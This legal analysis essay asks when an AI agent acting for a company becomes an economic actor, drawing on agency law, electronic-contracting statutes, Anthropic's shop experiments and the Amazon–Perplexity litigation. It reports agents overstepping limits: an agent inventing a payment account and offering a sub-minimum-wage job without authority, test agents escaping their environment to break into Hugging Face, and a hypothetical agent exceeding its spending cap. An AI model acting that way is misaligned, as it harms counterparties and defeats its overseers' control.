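# Where Internal Tool Use Ends and an AI System Becomes an Economic Actor

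## What the law already says about software that acts for people

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. Internal tool use means actions that stay inside the organisation running the agent, such as sorting files, checking invoices and drafting memos. An agent is an economic actor when it deals with outsiders, for example by handling orders, refunds and payments. The distinction matters to companies, regulators and courts, but the boundary is less obvious than these examples suggest.

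A furniture maker could give a purchasing system one of three levels of permission. At the first, the system reads timber suppliers' price lists and ranks them for the company's buyer. At the second, it also drafts an order, which the buyer reads and sends. At the third, it places the order itself, and the company may not find out until the timber arrives. The model, and how often it misreads prices, can be the same at all three levels. But a misread price leads only to a bad ranking at the first level, while at the third it can lead to a timber yard receiving a mistaken order for four hundred planks.

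The company's lawyer wants to know where internal tool use ends before someone in purchasing changes the setting. A legislator who wants records of what AI agents do in the market also needs to know, because otherwise the duty to keep records will apply even to spreadsheet macros. The designer of a registry needs the line to decide which agents belong in it, and an insurer needs it to decide which losses a policy covers. Liability depends on the line less strictly, since a company can owe damages, for instance to its own staff, for a system it uses only internally.

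For a long time, the question of how the law treats software that acts for people rarely came up. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, observe that many software agents to date have worked within one business, or between businesses under protocols both sides had already accepted. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, begins with a newer product, Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025. It could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights on ordinary websites, without those businesses first agreeing to a protocol.

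The discussion below refers to three parties. The deployer uses the AI agent for its own purposes, as the furniture maker does. The provider builds or offers the agent, if that is a different company. The counterparty is the party the agent deals with, here the timber yard.

### Three meanings of "economic actor"

The phrase has at least three senses, and arguments about AI agents often go wrong by sliding from one to another.

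In the participation sense, an economic actor is a system that deals with others. An AI agent that emails three timber yards to negotiate prices participates, even if a human signs every contract. In the binding sense, an economic actor is a system whose acts create obligations for its deployer, such as a debt for four hundred planks. In the rights-holding sense, an economic actor is a system that owns property, owes money and can sue in its own name, which would make it a legal person, like a human or a company.

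A system can participate without binding anyone, and it can bind its deployer without holding any rights. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical start-up whose human founder hires AI agents instead of staff. The agents lack legal personhood, but their conduct will still either comply with the law or break it. Rights-holding is therefore far too high a bar for deciding when outsiders need protection. Binding may also be too high a bar, because a system can mislead a counterparty without committing its deployer to anything. The participation sense is the useful one for distinguishing tools from actors, so "economic actor" has that meaning from here on.

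### Agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, and it involves three parties. The principal wants something done, the legal agent agrees to do it on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the third party deals with the agent. If the furniture maker employs a human buyer, the company is the principal, the buyer is the legal agent and the timber yard is the third party. In the 2020 student note *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, Powell stresses that each pair of parties has its own rights and obligations.

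In the United States, the standard account of agency law is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published in 2006. It is not a statute, but courts rely on it heavily. Under its definition, the principal must show that they agree to the agent acting for them, and the agent must agree to do so. Other common-law countries put less emphasis on consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a 1958 Australian judgment that describes agency as "an authority or capacity in one person to create legal relations" between the principal and third parties. That wording is closer to what the purchasing system does at its top setting, though it too refers to a person.

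Much of the doctrine deals with discretion, because no principal can spell out everything. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who must get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, with no instructions about how. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, though others charge $100 and $75. Since a reasonable person could read the order as allowing that choice, it probably falls within the assistant's actual authority, which covers what the principal's words imply as well as what they state. Duties of loyalty and care also govern how the agent uses this discretion. An agent who breaches them can lose pay and be liable for damages. The principal must cover the costs of an agent who stays within authority.

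Agency law also protects the third party who deals with an agent. Desai and Riedl point out that if the rules always favoured principals, a principal could keep the profitable contracts an agent made and disown the bad ones, and soon nobody would deal with agents. The law therefore lets the third party hold the principal to an authorised contract. It also gives agents a reason to say whom they represent, because an agent who conceals the principal's identity or existence becomes a party to the contract and is liable under it.

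That last protection fails with software because nobody can sue an AI agent. A timber yard that fills an anonymous order from one has to find the person behind it or go unpaid.

Under the Restatement, an AI agent cannot itself be a legal agent, because only a person can be a principal or an agent. As Powell sets out, a person for this purpose is an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and owe duties. Anything else that people use to change their legal position is an instrumentality. The notes to the rule draw heavily on cases about animals, including one in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery and another in which a court held that nobody can sue a dog. The Restatement puts computer programs in the same category: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them."

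Kolt reads the first two words of that sentence as a sign that advances in technology could produce a different rule. He also notes that the Restatement's drafters cited only one article in support of the current rule, Joseph Sommer's *Against Cyberlaw* (2000), and passed over earlier scholarship on the other side. In Powell's summary, Sommer argued that a programmed machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, has no will beyond its programming, cannot be sued, and has no interests of its own.

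### Electronic contracting statutes and registries

Contract statutes reflect much the same view, but for a different reason. Their drafters wanted to make sure that a deal did not fail merely because a computer had made it, not to defend a theory of agency.

The earliest of the three relevant texts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The Conference drafts statutes for American states to enact, and nearly all of them have enacted this one. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though the circumstances can show that agreement without a formal document. It removes obstacles to electronic records and signatures and leaves the substance to existing law, and its drafters insist that it is not a general law of contract.

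Congress followed in 2000 with the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN. It covers transactions in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, but largely yields to state law in states that have adopted the official text of UETA. Under E-SIGN, a contract does not lose its legal force solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

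The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers the use of automated systems to form or perform contracts, from the first offer to termination. A model law binds no one until a legislature enacts it, and UNCITRAL notes in its status lists that states may depart from the text when they enact it. UNCITRAL's September overview of enactments (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for the 2024 law, so its uptake is hard to judge. Its 1996 predecessor on electronic commerce had reached more than 90 states by the time the new law appeared. Legislatures are still working on the subject. For example, the Parliament of Mauritius' *Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026* provides for the recognition of contracts formed by automated message systems.

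American lawyers turn first to UETA's term "electronic agent". The term covers software, or any other automated tool, that a person uses to start a step in a deal or to answer the other side's messages or conduct. The tool must do this on its own, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual". E-SIGN's definition is almost the same, but its test is whether a person was reviewing at the time of the action.

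UETA's drafters give two examples. In the first, a customer orders a book on a shop's website, and the shop's machine takes and confirms the order with no employee involved, so the shop has acted through an electronic agent. In the second, a carmaker's computer sends an order to a supplier's computer, which confirms it and arranges shipment, so both sides are automated. If an employee of the supplier reads and accepts the order instead, only the carmaker's side is automated. The same reasoning applies to the purchasing system's settings. The furniture maker contracts through an electronic agent when the system sends an order unread, but not when the buyer reads the drafted order and sends it, because a person has then reviewed it.

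Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The official comment on the definition describes it as "a tool of that person" who employs it, and holds the user of a tool responsible for the results because the tool has no volition of its own. According to the comment, written in 1999, the Act assumes that electronic agents work only within preset programming. But it also says that, within the Act's useful life, developments in artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically", perhaps by learning from experience and rewriting their own instructions. In that case, it says, courts may interpret the definition to include the new abilities.

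The comment leaves room for the definition of an electronic agent to expand, but it contains no prediction that such a system would stop being a tool. Under its wording, a court could treat today's AI agents as electronic agents and keep the user responsible for them without deciding whether they have wills.

A quarter of a century later, UNCITRAL still treated software as a tool, even though it was drafting with AI systems in mind. Its "automated system" may be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic, as AI systems generally are. UNCITRAL acknowledges that it can be hard to explain what an AI system did, or to trace its output to the will of a particular party. But it avoids the word "autonomous" and refers to a system's "actions", never its "decisions", so that no one infers that the software has an independent will.

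The Model Law also defines an automated system as one that can act without the "necessary" review or intervention of a human being. The drafters added "necessary" so that human oversight alone would not take a system outside the law. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer watches orders scroll past on a screen and could stop one but need not approve any. The system is still automated under the Model Law, but under UETA's wording, which lacks "necessary", a lawyer might try to argue that somebody had reviewed the order.

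Finally, agent registries would keep records linking an AI agent, or its provider, to a legal person who is responsible for it. They are meant to address the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's worry, quoted by Kolt, that agents nobody can identify or switch off "may end up like space junk".

### Why the line cannot rest on what the software is

Taken together, these texts show that software does not cross the legal line from tool to actor by becoming clever or independent enough. Kolt draws the line in roughly that way: language models that produce text on request are tools under human control, whereas AI agents "are not mere tools, but actors". That is a fair description of the technology, but it does not work as a legal boundary. The bookshop's 1999 website could not plan anything, yet it made contracts with strangers all day. A far more capable system could spend a week reorganising the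 furniture maker's archive, choosing its own methods and writing its own code, without dealing with anyone.

So in these texts, software can form contracts and still be a tool. Calling it a tool or a participant in dealings doesn't establish whether an outsider has anything at stake.

UETA and the Model Law both apply to software because of its effect on another person. Read alone, UETA's definition of an electronic agent would cover a program that renames files overnight, since the program initiates actions and no one reviews them. But the Act applies only to transactions, which it defines as dealings "between two or more persons" in business, commercial or governmental affairs. The Model Law excludes such a program by covering only the formation and performance of contracts.

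The scope of the contracting statutes is good evidence for where the line should be, but it does not settle the exact position. The drafters were removing obstacles to electronic trade and had little reason to consider systems that affect outsiders without contracting with them, such as one that answers a customer's question wrongly or asks suppliers for quotes it will never take up. Activity covered by the statutes certainly belongs on the economic side of the line, but other activity may belong there too.

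### The dispute over tools and agents

The instrumentality rule has long had both critics and defenders, and Kolt cites both. John Fischer argued in 1997 that if a business uses a computer just as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Matthew Scherer made a deeper point in 2018, that agency law already expects agents to be intelligent, to exercise discretion, and sometimes to do the opposite of what the principal told them. Because agency law has dealt with disobedient agents for centuries, it looks like a better guide to AI agents than the law governing tools.

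Powell disputes the basis of the rule, arguing that the Restatement's scepticism concerned automated programs, which follow set instructions in a structured environment. Autonomous systems plan and cope with events nobody foresaw. Powell concludes that the law should recognise them as persons for the purposes of agency.

The argument counts against one of Sommer's reasons, that a machine merely follows its programming, but does little to weaken the others. An AI agent owes no legal duties and nobody can sue it. Only legislators or courts could change that, however capable the agent becomes. How long "at present" lasts may therefore depend at least as much on changes in the law as on changes in the software.

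Defenders of the rule make two kinds of argument. The first is that the relationship between a principal and a software agent would be a sham. Anthony Bellia wrote in 2001 that a bot with actual authority would make the tie between principal and agent "unrecognizable". Desai and Riedl agree. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), says that software, unlike a human agent, does not agree to be under the principal's control. The threat of a lawsuit or lost pay, which keeps human agents honest, also has no effect on software.

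The other argument is about who ends up paying, and its strength lies in a concrete case.

Suppose the furniture maker caps the system's orders at £5,000 and it places one for £50,000. If the system is a tool, the company is responsible for the order, subject to the ordinary law of mistake. If the system is a legal agent, the company can argue that it exceeded its authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists this defence among the usual ways principals try to escape liability, along with denying that any agency existed. The timber yard would then have to show that the company had led it to believe the system had that authority. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt also quotes, concludes that agency stops being useful where the speed, autonomy and opacity of AI cause the most trouble.

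Desai and Riedl also warn that if people treat software as a human agent, it could end up with legal personhood and liability shields, which would erode accountability. An airline has already suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, though the tribunal rejected the defence.

Kolt, like Desai and Riedl, takes a position between outright rejection and Powell's personhood. Kolt accepts that the apparent consensus is against treating AI agents as legal agents, and uses agency law only as an "analytic lens" to identify four problems: the agent may know things its user does not, it may misjudge its authority, it may serve interests other than the user's, and it may hand work to other agents. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform faces all four. Kolt doubts that the traditional remedies of incentives, monitoring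 and penalties will work on software that is fast and hard to interpret, and calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

Desai and Riedl treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to engineering for ways to satisfy it. An AI agent can buy blueberries only if the shop's systems accept the order, so the interfaces between programs can set limits that a human agent might ignore. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt for focusing on harm to principals and neglecting the third parties whom agency law also protects. This is a little harsh overall, because Kolt does cite harm to third parties as a reason to make AI agents answer to interests beyond their users'. But the criticism is fair for contracts, because Kolt's four problems arise mostly between the user and the agent, and solving them all could still leave the timber yard unable to tell whether it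 could trust an order.

The line is best drawn from the timber yard's point of view. The dispute over whether software is a tool or an agent matters a great deal when an order has gone wrong and somebody must bear the loss, but much less to whether a dealing took place. That depends on facts the yard can describe without any theory of software. Those facts yield four tests: reach (whether the action reached anyone outside the furniture maker), commitment (whether it bound the company), reliance (whether the yard has acted on it, perhaps by cutting the timber or turning away another customer) and reversibility (whether anyone can still undo it).

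## Does the action reach someone outside the organisation?

Under the reach test, an order to the timber yard goes outside the furniture maker, and sorting old invoices does not. But "outside" could mean any of three boundaries. An engineer would probably think of the edge of the company's computer network, where software can log whatever leaves. A manager would probably think of the firm, meaning the offices, the staff and perhaps the sister companies under the same owner. A lawyer would ask about legal persons, such as humans and companies. All three boundaries give the same answer for the timber order, so people can easily pick one without noticing.

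### The boundary the law uses

UETA, the American model statute on electronic transactions, uses a legal boundary. It covers only transactions, which it defines as taking place "between two or more persons". The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws defined a person broadly, to include an individual, a corporation, a partnership, a trust, a government agency or "any other legal or commercial entity". Neither definition mentions networks or buildings.

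UETA's definition of a person differs slightly from the everyday sense of a legal person. The Act counts each department, board or commission of a state or county as a governmental agency, and therefore as a person. A county's parks and roads departments could apparently transact with each other under UETA, even if other law treats them as parts of one county. Anyone who borrows the boundary for a new rule should check how that rule defines a person.

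Agency law has much the same dividing line, which depends on whether an agent's acts change the legal relationship between the principal and a third party. A message can pass through many computers owned by other people without changing that relationship.

This boundary is also more practical, because an unpaid timber yard can sue a person but not a network. A log of messages leaving the network is still useful evidence because it shows where to look for dealings, but it cannot show which messages were dealings.

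### Four cases where the boundaries part

The choice matters in cases like these:

| Case | Does it leave the network? | Does it leave the firm? | Is it directed at another legal person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent moves money between two subsidiaries on one network | No | No | Yes |
| An employee settles a pay claim with the employer's agent | No | No | Yes |
| An internal agent sorts files on an outside cloud | Yes | Yes, as data | No |
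| An agent reads public web pages | Yes | Yes | No, if it only reads |

Suppose the furniture maker's owner has split the business into two companies, one for the workshop and one for the shops. They share a network and a finance system. An AI agent moves £200,000 from the workshop company to the shop company to cover rent. Legally, one company has paid or lent money to another, even though a manager would see the transfer as internal.

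The transfer could affect the timber yard, which sold its planks to the workshop company. If that company fails, the yard can normally claim only against that company's assets, which may now be £200,000 smaller. If the workshop and the shops were two departments of a single company, the same transfer would be internal bookkeeping, and the yard could claim against all of the company's assets.

A large group may make thousands of such transfers a day, and a registry designer may not want any of them reported. That is a fair reason to exempt them, but the exemption should be written into the rule. Choosing the firm as the boundary would hide all dealings between sister companies, including those that matter to creditors.

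An employee can count as an outside party when the matter is her own pay. If she asks the company's AI agent for last year's sales figures, she is acting for the company, and the answer stays inside it. If she then asks the agent, in the same chat window, to settle a dispute over her overtime, she is acting for herself, with rights against her employer. A company can act only through people, so the same employee can be part of it in one dealing and its counterparty in another. Whether an action reaches someone outside the organisation therefore depends on the capacity in which the person receives it, which a log of senders and recipients won't show.

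If the file-sorting agent runs on rented servers, every file it touches leaves the company's network for another company's machines. But the agent isn't dealing with the cloud company, which handles the files much as a postal service handles letters. The two companies deal with each other through the hosting contract, which people presumably signed before the agent started. Sending the files may raise separate questions of confidentiality.

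This changes if the agent can rent more servers when it runs short, because then it is buying something from the cloud company. UETA's definition of an "automated transaction" also includes performance under an existing contract, as well as the making of a new one. A lawyer could argue that metered use, where each hour of running adds to the bill, counts as such performance. On that reading, almost any program on a rented server would take part in transactions. A workable test should therefore depend on whom the action is directed at, regardless of whose machines it passes through.

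The web-reading agent is the furniture maker's purchasing system at its lowest setting, where it collects price lists and ranks them. It sends requests to the timber yards' servers all day, but nobody at a yard receives an offer, a question or a promise. The reading is more like looking in a shop window than an action "between" the yard and the furniture maker. If the agent logs in, fills in an enquiry form or reserves stock, it has started to deal with the yard.

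These cases make the test more exact. An action reaches outside the organisation when the agent directs it at another legal person and that person receives it on their own behalf.

### A shop inside an office

Experiments by the AI company Anthropic raise some difficulties for this version, though Anthropic ran them to study how well its models could do business. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used the company's internal messaging platform to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees.

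Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, evaluates AI safety. Its staff restocked the shelves, and the company also acted as the wholesaler without revealing this to the model, Claudius. Claudius had an email tool for contacting suppliers, but the tool could not send real emails.

The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

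Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a larger version of the experiment, with newer models, a second machine in San Francisco and shops in New York and London. Claudius could now create payment links and collect money before ordering. A second AI agent acted as its chief executive. In one message, it congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, about twice the target, and put the total so far at $2,649.20 against a quarterly goal of $15,000. After this agent was added, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

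Whether Claudius was an internal tool depends on the boundary used. By the network boundary, its sales were internal, since it dealt with customers on the company's own platform. The firm boundary gives a similar answer if Anthropic was the seller. But each customer was a separate person buying goods, so by the legal-person boundary Claudius was an economic actor from its first sale. This holds whether the seller was Anthropic or Andon Labs, which Anthropic's write-up leaves unclear. An employee who paid into the payment account Claudius invented could have lost their own money.

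One episode comes close to the pay example. A staff member told Claudius that people were taking items without paying. Claudius asked the staff member to become its security officer and began to negotiate a wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. The staff member already worked for Anthropic, but was a counterparty when negotiating their own wages.

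The answer is different for suppliers. In the first phase, Claudius's orders went to Andon Labs, a separate company that had agreed to take part in an experiment. In the second phase, Anthropic still gave Claudius no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a human before any purchase. That is near the purchasing system's middle setting, where the agent prepares an order and a person places it. Claudius was therefore an economic actor towards its customers but close to an internal tool towards its suppliers. A registry form with a single box for "internal use only" could not describe it correctly, so the test has to be applied to each type of action separately.

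Anthropic later moved Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters tried to get free goods from it. If the boundary were the firm, Claudius would have become an economic actor on the day it moved, even though its job stayed the same. The move would make no difference if the boundary were the legal person, because the reporters and the Anthropic staff were all separate legal persons.

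A later experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), is an even clearer case. In it, 69 employees each let a Claude agent buy and sell personal belongings for them, with a budget of $100. The agents negotiated in ordinary language on the office messaging platform, without going back to the employees for approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods. The whole experiment took place within one firm and on one platform, but the deals were between people with different interests. In runs that Anthropic used to compare models, a broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when a stronger model represented the seller and $38 when a weaker one did.

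Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, but people had agreed to honour the agents' deals from only one run. One of the other three runs used the same model throughout as the real one, so nobody could have told from the software which deals people would carry out.

These were small experiments with friendly customers, so they provide little evidence of how often AI agents harm the people they deal with. They are still useful for drawing a boundary, because they show that an action can take place inside the office without being confined to the company's own affairs.

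### Reaching an outsider without dealing with one

An agent can also affect someone outside the organisation without engaging in commerce. In July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The agents did reach an outsider, Hugging Face, but it would be strange to call the victim of an intrusion a counterparty. The word "between" in UETA's definition supports this distinction, because a break-in is something one party does to another. Anti-hacking statutes and claims for damages exist for such cases. A regulator may well want records that link an intruding agent to a responsible company, but that is an argument for security rules and doesn't show that the agents were taking part in business.

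### Amazon, Perplexity and two kinds of permission

The problem is harder when an agent plainly deals with an outsider who wants it to stay away. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can use a shopper's Amazon account to browse and buy. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

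Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to the summary in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, whether or not the shoppers had given theirs.

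On 4 August a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, vacated the injunction without deciding which of the two permissions takes priority. The federal statute applies to "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. As Cooley describes it, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the shopper's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the shopper's machine carries out on Amazon's site, so Perplexity never communicates directly with Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", which meant that it could not be the one with access either.

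On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the legal information site FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place on 10 September.

The ruling addresses only whether Amazon is likely to succeed under two anti-hacking statutes, on the facts so far. The panel said it was not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and it left open claims in contract and tort. The panel added in a footnote, also quoted in McCarthy's post, that Amazon could still "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users".

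Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, on the evening of 20 September and filed an amended complaint against Perplexity the next day. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". In the notice, Amazon relied on its contract with the shoppers rather than on any promise by Meta. Amazon's spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's choice not to take part.

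So there are two permissions: the shopper's, which bears on whether the agent is acting for the shopper, and Amazon's, which bears on whether the agent may use its store. Either can exist without the other. A shopper can send an agent that Amazon has banned, and Amazon could admit an agent that then buys something its user never wanted. The AI AGENT Act, a bill before the US Senate, would link the two by requiring covered platforms to admit agents that their users have authorised, as Davis Wright Tremaine explain.

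Permission does not decide whether an action reaches someone outside the organisation. If Comet's assistant orders a kettle from Amazon, the order reaches Amazon whether or not Amazon tolerates the assistant. A test that depended on the platform's consent could perversely exempt agents from the duties of an economic actor because the platform had not allowed them.

The case also shows why the network boundary should not be dismissed altogether. The Ninth Circuit took access to mean entering a computer system, so the route of the messages mattered a great deal. The result might have been different if Perplexity's own servers had connected to Amazon's. But the judges used the route to work out who had entered. Once they decided it was the shopper, the dealing was between the shopper and Amazon, with Perplexity as the provider.

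It is uncertain how far that holds for other agents. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, thinks the opinion encourages courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. He writes that the law treats the provider as the one acting once its help crosses some "undefined and currently invisible line". When an agent shops from its provider's servers, a lawyer can't assume that the user is the only person on the buyer's side.

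Goldman also worries that if websites use their terms to put up more barriers, ordinary people could become liable for visiting a site without checking that they had permission. But he sees a case for backing a site owner who has stated its wishes as clearly as Amazon did. Site terms affect even the agent that only reads price lists, because a timber yard's terms might forbid automated visits and the furniture maker might be in breach. That would be a reason to stop the visits, but reading the price lists still wouldn't be trade.

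### Too much and too little

With persons as the boundary, the reach test picks up dealings that a network log or an organisation chart would miss, such as the transfer between sister companies and the sale of a snack to a colleague. It also picks up a lot that hardly matters, such as an automatic reply that the workshop is closed on Monday or a query about where a delivery is, because these messages concern business and are directed at another person. A registry that included every agent capable of sending them would fill up with email assistants, making the few agents that spend money hard to find.

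More seriously, the reach test leaves out some decisions that affect outsiders. Suppose the furniture maker has an agent score customers who ask to pay in instalments, and a clerk sends refusals to everyone below a certain score. The score determines who gets credit, but under the reach test the agent is an internal tool because the clerk sends the letters. That classification is defensible, since a person acted and the company answers for it. But a legislator who wants to protect the customers will need a rule about decisions that affect outsiders, whoever delivers them.

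Human approval creates a similar gap between a system's setting and how people use it. At the purchasing system's middle setting, the buyer reads and sends each drafted order, so the buyer is the one who reaches the timber yard. That description is barely accurate if the buyer approves two hundred orders in a morning without opening them. UETA's definition of an automated transaction depends on whether an individual reviews the acts or records "in the ordinary course". A lawyer for the yard could argue that clicking a button two hundred times is not review, and that the company was in practice ordering through an electronic agent. To classify the system correctly, the company's lawyer would have to find out what the buyer actually does, because the setting is the same in both cases.

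## Does the action bind the deployer to a commitment?

Under the commitment test, an AI agent is an economic actor only when its action creates, changes or ends a legal obligation between its deployer and someone else. A timber order meets this condition because it obliges the furniture maker to pay. An automatic reply saying that the workshop is closed on Monday does not, since it creates no obligation. The reach test treats both actions the same way.

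Whether an AI agent's action binds its deployer can be hard to establish, even for a small purchase. Suppose the furniture maker opens a workshop in Ohio, where UETA is in force. The manager tells an AI agent to buy a dust extractor for no more than $500. A tool dealer's sales software offers one for $740, and the agent accepts. Nobody at either company reads the messages until the extractor arrives.

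### Offer and acceptance

The dealer's message must first amount to an offer, which is a proposal definite enough for the other side to accept. In its comments on UETA, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives two examples. In one, A emails an offer to buy widgets for delivery next Tuesday, and B emails back an acceptance. That agreement would be unenforceable under American sales law because neither email gives a quantity. In the other, A offers to buy 100 widgets for $1,000, and the emails meet the requirement. The dealer's message names one extractor, a price and a date, so it meets the requirement too.

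On an ordinary shopping website, the listed price is usually an invitation to make an offer, the customer's order is the offer, and the shop accepts it by confirming the order or shipping the goods.

Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, and an electronic agent can also form one with a human. Contract law normally looks for an intention to make the deal, and the drafters find it in the programming and use of the machine. Under section 15, a message can count as received even if no individual knows it has arrived.

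The Model Law is worded more cautiously. Under article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract "on the sole ground" that no human reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it, but it may refuse on other grounds. UNCITRAL mentions the case of a contract that itself requires human involvement. If the workshop and the dealer had agreed that a manager must sign every order, article 5 would not stop a court from refusing to enforce this one.

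American sales law generally requires a signed record for goods costing $500 or more, which is also the manager's limit. Under UETA, an electronic record and signature satisfy this requirement, and the drafters accept a company's name on an automatic purchase order as its signature.

### Whose contract it is

The next step is attribution, which treats the software's action as the action of a particular person. Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". The drafters' comment gives three examples of purchase orders that meet this condition: one typed by the person, one typed by an employee with authority, and one issued by the person's computer because the person programmed it to order goods when stock information falls within certain parameters.

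The extractor order looks most like the third, but the workshop's lawyer would point out that the computer in the comment did what its owner had programmed it to do, whereas this agent broke its limit. The dealer's lawyer would reply that the drafters' prefatory note makes no such exception when it says that the actions of machines that people program and use "will bind the user of the machine". I think the text supports much of the dealer's case, though a court could look beyond the text.

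The dealer also had no way of seeing the $500 limit, while the manager chose the agent and gave it the means to buy.

Attribution establishes who the buyer is, but not everything the buyer owes. Under Section 9, the effect of the record depends on its context and on other law, including ordinary contract law. The workshop can therefore accept that the order was its own and still argue, for instance, that it made a mistake.

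E-SIGN, the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, has a clause on electronic agents that requires the agent's action to be "legally attributable to the person to be bound" but gives no method for deciding when it is. A lawyer has to look for one in UETA, the parties' agreements or general contract law.

Under article 7 of the Model Law, actions are attributed by any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, so the workshop would not escape it at this stage just because the $740 bill was a surprise. UNCITRAL leaves unexpected outcomes to other rules, such as the law of mistake and an optional article 8 on when the other party may rely on an unexpected action.

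The European Law Institute (ELI), a body of lawyers that drafts model rules, is more protective of consumers. Its fellows adopted a set of rules on digital assistants on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). When a digital assistant departs from reasonable expectations, article 22 limits the attribution of its actions to the consumer (*ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*).

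In an example from the law firm Proskauer, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the AI tool buys a pair from Britain for £250. The Model Law still attributes the purchase to the user, though the user may have a defence, while under the European rules the user could dispute the attribution itself. At the webinar, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University worried that allowing such disputes could be unfair to traders. Her worry is reasonable, since the shoe shop may have done nothing wrong, but a consumer is also less able than a company to test an agent before using it.

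For consumers, payment is a separate matter. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that American law presumes a consumer authorised a transfer from their bank account if they gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent then went beyond what they intended. A shopper could therefore lose a dispute with the bank and still have an argument against the shop.

### Which terms the agent accepted

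Under Section 14 of UETA, the substantive law that governs the contract determines its terms. The workshop's agent agreed to a price and a delivery date, but the dealer's standard terms may also restrict returns, limit the warranty and send disputes to arbitration.

Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, argues that AI agents make assent harder to locate. In an ordinary online purchase, one person sees the product, can read the terms and clicks a button. With an agent, the manager may instruct it weeks before it picks a seller, and the terms may change in between. A household agent told to replace a water filter might choose one whose terms turn the purchase into a subscription.

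Courts have been reluctant to strike down standard online terms, partly because the customer had a chance to read them. Patel thinks this reason is weaker when the customer never saw the checkout page. That seems right for unusual terms such as the subscription, but less convincing for ordinary ones, because the manager chose not to visit the checkout and a business that uses software to shop can expect it to encounter standard terms. Patel advises saving the exact terms in force at the time of purchase and keeping a log that separates what the user instructed from what the system inferred.

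### Actual authority without a person

If a human buyer had placed the $740 order, the dealer's case would start with agency law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has actual authority when the agent "reasonably believes", from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. A buyer told to stop at $500 could hardly have reasonably believed that the manager wanted a $740 order, unless the manager had accepted similar overspending before. The buyer would also have breached a duty to stay within authority.

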